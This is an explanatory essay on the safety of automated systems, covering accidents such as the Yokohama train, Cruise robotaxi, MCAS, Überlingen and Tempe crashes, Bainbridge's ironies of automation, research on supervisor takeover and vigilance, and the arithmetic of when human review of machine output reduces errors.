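But the two switches may share a power supply, a batch of bad parts or a technician who sets both wrongly. Suppose one fault in ten disables both at once. The chance of losing both to a shared fault is then a tenth of 0.0044, or 0.00044, which is far greater than the chance of two separate faults. Overall, the pair fails in about one demand in 2,200. The second switch makes the boiler about ten times safer, compared with about 170 times if the switches were independent. A third identical switch would barely help, because the shared fault would probably disable it too.

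Spending money on a different kind of device usually does more good than buying another of the same kind. A temperature sensor with its own wiring could detect an overheating boiler even if a fault had disabled every pressure switch.

### The train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire.

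Two wires carried the direction of travel to the train's motor controllers, one live for outbound trips and the other for inbound trips. If neither was live, the controllers kept the last direction in memory. In the hour before the crash, the outbound wire wore through where it rubbed against a steel edge. The train was already going outbound, so it carried on normally. At the far end of the line, the inbound wire went live and the train returned normally. When it was due to leave again, the outbound wire was dead and the controllers still had "inbound" in memory.

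Equipment at the station checked the direction before the train left. But the train's reply depended on a third wire, which selected the leading cab, and that wire was working. The reply was therefore "outbound", but the train set off inbound. Eight seconds later it hit the buffers at 25 kilometres an hour, when they could cope with only 10.

The train also had a detector for backward movement, designed by its maker for trains that roll back on a slope. It compared the turning of the wheels with the signal on the two direction wires, and worked only if one of those wires was live. The break that sent the train the wrong way had therefore disabled the detector too. A separate system should have braked any train that ran past the end of the platform, but because the train was running the wrong way, the antenna this system relied on was at the back. It reached the protected stretch of track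 only after the front of the train had hit the buffers.

A driver would have had eight seconds to notice and brake, and quite likely would have. The two dispatchers watching every train on the line found out after the crash, from an emergency-brake alarm and a passenger's call. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, six other Japanese operators of driverless trains compare the direction held by several devices and keep the train still if the directions differ. The line's older trains had no memory in their motor controllers, so with the same broken wire they would probably have stayed in the station.

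Inspection did not help either, since the monthly check 11 days earlier had recorded the wiring as good. The motor controllers and the switching circuit had each worked well on other trains, and the danger came from combining them. The railway and the manufacturer held 32 design meetings without examining what would happen if a direction wire went dead. They also disagreed about who was responsible for making the parts work safely together.

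### The robotaxi that pulled over

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had working sensors and brakes, but its software chose the wrong fallback. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until then, the robotaxi had correctly tracked both her and the other car, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The robotaxi then hit her and stopped.

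According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the car's software decided after a collision whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. Fortune (2024) reports that the software classified this crash as a side impact. The car pulled over with the woman pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (about six metres) and severely injuring her.

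Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was and had made errors about the point of impact and the car's own position (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The findings are credible because they reflect badly on Cruise, which commissioned the analysis, but outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because the public version is redacted (Koopman, 2024).

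A driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look before moving the car. Remote staff had no realistic chance to intervene, because a car at 5 miles an hour covers six metres in less than three seconds. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

Pulling over is a good response to most minor crashes, but it can kill a person underneath the car. If the software cannot account for a pedestrian it was tracking a moment ago, it should keep the car still, even though this may block a lane unnecessarily.

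### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX airliner because the aircraft's large engines, mounted well forward, tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

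On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor supplying MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots raised it with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

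Unlike the passengers in Yokohama, the pilots of these aircraft were trained and could stop the automatic action. Two switches between their seats cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off several other warnings, which made the cause hard to find. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back with the hand wheel.

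Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

### The collision over Überlingen

In the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, an automatic system gave better instructions than a person did. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided at night at almost 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each gives its own crew a visual and spoken instruction.

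BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence to the second:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
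| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and he mistakenly told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

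The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance had switched off his direct telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried 11 times to call him.

The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol later simulated the encounter and found that the two aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instruction accurately. This is good evidence that the automatic instruction was better, but TCAS could not control either aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to follow its instruction, and their flight manual gave priority to the controller. International rules were unclear, and some left the choice to the pilot. Regulators have since made clear that pilots must follow TCAS, and some newer airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically.

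The software also had a flaw. Each aircraft's protection depended on what the other crew did, but when the Tupolev descended against its instruction, the version of TCAS in service kept instructing the Boeing to descend too. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the instructions. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had responded.

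### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control to keep the pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes can happen when a pilot blacks out in a tight turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to them.

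The system uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft and a digital map to find the ground ahead. It keeps predicting the aircraft's path and starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a case in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the F-16 upright and away from the ground.

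The system waits this long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If it took over earlier, it would interrupt them constantly, and they would want to switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, says the system should act only when it has to. If no attentive pilot would have left the recovery so late, a takeover almost always means that the pilot is not reacting.

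Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its *Auto GCAS* gives the highest current count: 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, probably because that page is older. Some of these pilots might have recovered on their own at the last moment, but an unconscious one would not have. Counts of saves also leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type, but that figure is a claim about capability rather than a record from service.

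### The first emergency use of Autoland

Autoland, made by the electronics company Garmin, is designed for a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage by itself. It picks an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air that had taken off from Aspen, Colorado. Two pilots and no passengers were on board, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

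Early reports suggested that the pilots had passed out, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they had remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025)). The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The next day the King Air flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet (Thurber (2025), *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*), which is low enough to fly without cabin pressure and fits the operator's account.

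The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but it does not clearly show that the pilots needed it, since they could have switched the system off and might well have landed safely themselves. Engaging automatically was still sensible, because pilots who are short of oxygen often feel fine while their judgement fails. A drop in cabin pressure is therefore a better trigger than waiting for them to report a problem.

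### When automatic action helps

The table compares the systems, including what each automatic action costs if its trigger is false.

| System | Trigger | Automatic action | Cost if the trigger is false | Could a person correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Another aircraft on a collision course | Instructs the crew to climb or descend | A brief change of height | Yes; the crew do the flying |
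| Auto GCAS | Predicted path hits the ground | Rolls upright and pulls up | An interrupted manoeuvre | Yes, if the pilot is conscious |
| Autoland | Lost cabin pressure | Flies to an airport and lands | An unplanned landing | Yes; pilots can switch it off |
| MCAS | Steep angle from one sensor | Pushes the nose down repeatedly | A dive | Yes, but only with a quick diagnosis |
| Cruise | Apparent side impact | Pulls over | Possibly dragging someone | Not in time |
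| Yokohama train | Direction left in memory | Drives off | A train going the wrong way | Not from the control room |

False triggers matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that a certain emergency occurs once in a million hours of operation, and that a faulty sensor imitates it once in 100,000 hours. Ten out of every 11 automatic actions will then be responses to a false alarm. If *r* is the rate of real emergencies, *B* the harm that the action prevents in each, *f* the rate of false alarms and *H* the harm that each false alarm causes, the device is worth having only if

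*rB* > *fH*

At these rates, the device is worthwhile only if a false alarm does less than a tenth of the harm that the device prevents in a real emergency. This is easily true if the false alarm causes an unplanned landing, but not if it repeatedly pushes the aircraft towards the ground.

Designers can lower *f* by requiring two sensors to agree before the machine acts, but this makes the machine more likely to do nothing in a real emergency. If each sensor fails in 0.44% of demands, the chance that at least one of them has failed is nearly 0.9%. This is acceptable in the redesigned MCAS, because pilots can fly a 737 MAX without it. A system that must always act usually needs a third sensor, so that two can outvote a faulty one.

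The check also has to come from a source that the original fault cannot affect. In Yokohama, a sensor that measured the train's movement along the track and compared it with the station's order would have caught the error within a metre or two. For the Cruise car, a camera or pressure sensor underneath might have detected the woman after the main software lost track of her.

An override helps only if a person has time to use it and can tell that the automatic action is wrong. The King Air's pilots could see which airport Autoland had chosen and had minutes to decide whether to let it continue. The Lion Air pilots had about as much time, but nothing in the cockpit identified the system they were counteracting.

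## What happens when a supervisor has to take over

The Lion Air pilots had several minutes to work out what an automatic system was doing and still could not. Other supervisors get only seconds, often after hours without a problem. Designers keep people in this role because they handle unforeseen situations better than software does, but watching a machine prepares them poorly for suddenly having to run it.

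### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was thinking mainly of chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which tend to be the easy ones, and leave the operator with the rest.
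2. The operator now has two jobs, which are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens.
4. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. People get all three from controlling the process, which the operator no longer does.
5. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary control did.

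It follows that the most reliable automation may need the most expensive training, because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge added that nobody can properly check a computer that decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owner bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to catch its mistakes.

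The evidence for these steps is uneven. Later experiments provide strong support for the claim that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and reasonable support for the claim that they lose track of what it is doing. Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate because it may take years, and few experiments last that long. The claim that automation takes the easy tasks is now the weakest. Auto GCAS, for example, leaves normal flying to the pilot and takes over only in an emergency.

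### Attention and complacency

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which their performance levelled off.

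Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The claim is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps. But a supervisor who misses one emergency in four is a poor safeguard, and real emergencies are far rarer than the double steps were.

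Factories used to make operators write down instrument readings to keep them alert. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She proposed using automatic alarms to monitor the readings instead, though somebody then has to notice if the alarms stop working.

A complacent supervisor looks at something else because the automation seems to be working, unlike a bored radar operator, who tries to watch and fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not overcome it.

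In an earlier flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and others, people had to steer and manage fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. They missed many of the system's failures, especially when its reliability stayed constant. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the engines was their only task.

Some complacency is a sensible use of time. If an automated system fails once in 10,000 hours and a supervisor works 2,000 hours a year, the supervisor will wait five years on average for a failure. On almost every day until then, any other task will seem more urgent than watching the system.

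### Losing track of the system

Supervisors who have let an automated system make the decisions may understand the situation less well when they have to take over. In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide what to do next. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant.

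Wilson and colleagues interpret this experiment as showing the effect of losing information rather than losing control. If they are right, a supervisor could stay ready to take over by keeping informed, without touching the controls. But a better display may not be enough if people take in less information when they don't have to act on it.

Working out what state a system is in also takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in ten seconds has no time for that preparation.

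Even an attentive supervisor can be wrong about which mode the automation is in. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the other mode the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. Looking at the display more often would have helped only if the crew had noticed which mode it showed.

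### Loss of skill

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator raising the temperature of a chemical process makes a few adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, making it hard to tell whether the temperature is swinging because of a fault or because of the operator's own corrections.

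Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues supports the point about knowledge better than the one about manual skill. Airline pilots flew a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

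The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

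A fall of six percentage points is large, and the margin of error (1.6 to 10.5 points) excludes zero. But the study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over 2,000 examinations, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something.

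The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed, because loss of skill alone should not make doctors do worse with the software than they had done without it, unless they also relied on it too heavily. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without it.

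### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, researchers in Germany and the United States combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it did more at any of the four stages from acquiring information to acting, or if it covered more of those stages.

They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, a number that compares two rankings. It is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if performance always gets worse, and 0 if there is no pattern.

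| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved performance while the system worked, but seemed to worsen it when the automation broke down, a result that is much less certain. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found little or no effect, and one found an improvement.

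The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that crossed this line, the reported tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, close to the worst possible value. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so this threshold is promising but not established.

Kendall's tau also uses only the order of the results, so a half-second delay and a complete loss of control count the same if both put a system last. All but four of the experiments used students as participants.

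Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, object to using experiments like these to predict what will happen there. They think complex systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones, and would rather derive design principles from observing complex work. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a tau of −0.34 to a power station, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic finding, which accidents such as Air France 447 also support.

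### How quickly drivers take over

Driving offers far more data on takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the warning, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

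| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A sound instead of a purely visual warning | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
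| Being able to anticipate the warning | 0.54 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, sounds and anticipation each rest on five studies or fewer. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

A slow takeover can still be a good one. Drivers with plenty of time often check their mirrors and adjust their posture before they take the wheel, while a very fast response may be a panicked swerve. The claim that drivers who have more time also take over better comes from a review of 11 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a newer review, credits the finding to Zhang and colleagues, but they cited the earlier review for it and measured only how fast drivers took over.

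A takeover continues after the driver touches the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their average takeover time to decide how much warning is safe. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where drivers face no physical danger, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. If a fleet hands over control 1,000 times a day with ten seconds' warning, and 99.9% of drivers take over within that time, about one driver a day will still be too late.

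### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software and one operator in the driver's seat. The sequence below comes from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

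| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
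| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

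The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It treated an unknown object with no record as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane to continue along that lane. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the software didn't alert her when it began. After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if slowing at 7 metres per second squared or less could prevent the collision, although the car could manage about 9. Since 7 was not enough, the software slowed the car gently, even though braking at the limit of 7 would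 have reduced the force of the impact.

Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed the pedestrian braking was designed for.

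WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that, according to the police, the operator was watching the television show *The Voice*. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet had not required her input for 19 minutes. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds.

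The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. A rough calculation supports this. The car was about 74 metres from her 3.9 seconds before the impact, travelling at 45 miles an hour. An operator who saw her then and braked hard two seconds later would have stopped after about 62 metres. This assumes that Herzberg was visible at that distance at night. Investigators at the site found that people could see much further than the car's video suggested.

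The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, which gave complacency plenty of time to develop. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB named the failure of the operator, whom prosecutors later charged, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable, because Uber relied on a person to do a kind of watching that people had been known to do badly since Mackworth's experiments, and it allowed one second for a takeover, much less than the average in Zhang and colleagues' data.

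### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 noticed at once that they had to take over. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, so the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected.

The engines and controls still worked. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the readings returned, within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

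France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that neither of the two pilots had trained to fly by hand at high altitude when speed readings were unreliable. An aircraft responds differently in thin air, and the pilot at the controls, much like Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operator, overcorrected as the plane rolled from side to side.

The aircraft had also changed mode. An A330 normally prevents its pilots from stalling it, however hard they pull back, but this one had lost that protection along with its speed readings. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped because the measured speed had become so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back.

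Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way and landed safely, so a sudden handover doesn't always end in disaster. On Air France 447, a camera checking that the crew were awake and watching would have detected nothing wrong. That crew needed practice and clearer information about what the aircraft was doing.

### Do the remedies work?

Many cars now have a camera that sounds an alarm if the driver looks away for too long. The Uber car had a camera pointing at its operator, but its recordings only helped investigators after the crash. An alarm that sounded whenever she looked down for three seconds would have gone off seven times in the three minutes before the crash. The last would have come about three seconds before impact, possibly too late, but the earlier ones might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

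A camera can measure where people look but not what they notice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added a picture of a gorilla to a lung scan. When radiologists searched the scan for nodules, 83% failed to report the gorilla, although many of them had looked straight at it.

Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Since the Air France 447 crash, regulators have required airline pilots to practise stall recovery in simulators.

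In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers were a second faster on their second takeover. Some of that gain may have come from expecting another request, which a driver on a real motorway would not do after six months without one. The Polish study also casts doubt on the idea that a little practice is enough. The doctors did almost half of their examinations without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either that much practice did not protect their skill, or the fall had another cause.

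An earlier warning might have prevented the Tempe crash. About 19 minutes before it, the software had sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the same operator took control three seconds later. If it had sounded a similar alert 5.2 seconds before the impact, when it first reclassified Herzberg, and the operator had again needed three seconds, she could have started braking a little over two seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software may have often reclassified harmless objects, so an alert each time could have produced constant false alarms, which operators learn to ignore.

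Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings level for as long as it could. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems look for unusual trends as well as readings outside their limits, so that the operator learns of a problem while it is still small.

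Another option is to automate less, so that the person always has something to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Participants who decided when to release the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than those who left everything to the computer. This fits the idea that people stay readier if they choose the action.

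A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed but leaves the driver to monitor it, which people do badly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on such cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, while others did not. A car that left the steering to the driver and braked only in an emergency, as Volvo's own system did when Uber's software was off, would keep the driver busier.

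None of these remedies helps much if a failure leaves only a second or two to respond. Bainbridge thought that such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

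## What human review of a machine's output adds and costs

A person reviewing a finished result usually has time to think or ask a colleague, which makes the job look easier than taking over a moving machine. But the reviewer often sees only the result, like the inspector of the lathe's overnight work, while a driver who takes over can see the road.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer checks every output, corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, for example by scrapping a good part. The remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

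final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The table follows 1,000 outputs from each of two machines.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 (*c* = 60%) | 3 (*c* = 30%) |
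| Errors the reviewer misses | 40 | 7 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 27 (*f* = 3%) | about 10 (*f* = 1%) |
| Errors after review | 67 | about 17 |

Review cuts the worse machine's error rate from 10% to 6.7%, but raises the better machine's from 1% to about 1.7%. In every 1,000 outputs, the better machine makes only ten errors for its reviewer to catch, and the reviewer spoils about ten of the 990 correct outputs. Review reduces that machine's errors only if the reviewer is more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, compared with more than nine times for the worse machine.

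The lower *c* for the better machine is realistic, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures of cluttered objects for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. This is partly because people who expect to find nothing answer "no" more readily, which lowers *f* as well as *c*. A reviewer can raise *c* by rejecting more outputs, but will also spoil more good ones. Raising *c* while lowering *f* takes more time, more skill or better information.

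### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In cancer screening, a false alarm means more tests and some anxious weeks, while a missed cancer may cost a life. If a missed error does harm *M* and a spoiled output does harm *S*, review is worth having when

*ecM* > (1 − *e*)*fS*

In every 1,000 outputs from the better machine, the reviewer corrects three of the ten errors and spoils about ten correct outputs. Review therefore reduces total harm if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a spoiled output. If a missed error does 20 times as much, the ten errors do as much harm without review as 200 spoiled outputs. With review, the seven remaining errors and the ten spoiled outputs together do as much harm as about 150. Total harm falls by a quarter, although the number of errors rises from ten to about 17.

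Reviewing the worse machine's outputs can do more harm than good, even though the reviewer corrects more outputs (60) than they spoil (27). This happens if spoiling an output does more than 2.2 times as much harm as missing an error, which could be true where rejecting a good part stops an assembly line.

Review also takes time, which the inequality leaves out. At two minutes an output, checking 1,000 outputs takes about 33 hours. If that produces three corrections, each one takes about 11 hours of work. That much work may be justified to correct a cancer diagnosis but not to fix a misspelt address.

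### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to output review.

The differences were measured with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

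| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people scored higher with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two working alone scored higher still, on average, than the pair. Working as a pair improved scores when the person was the stronger partner and lowered them when the AI was, which is when owners are most tempted to automate.

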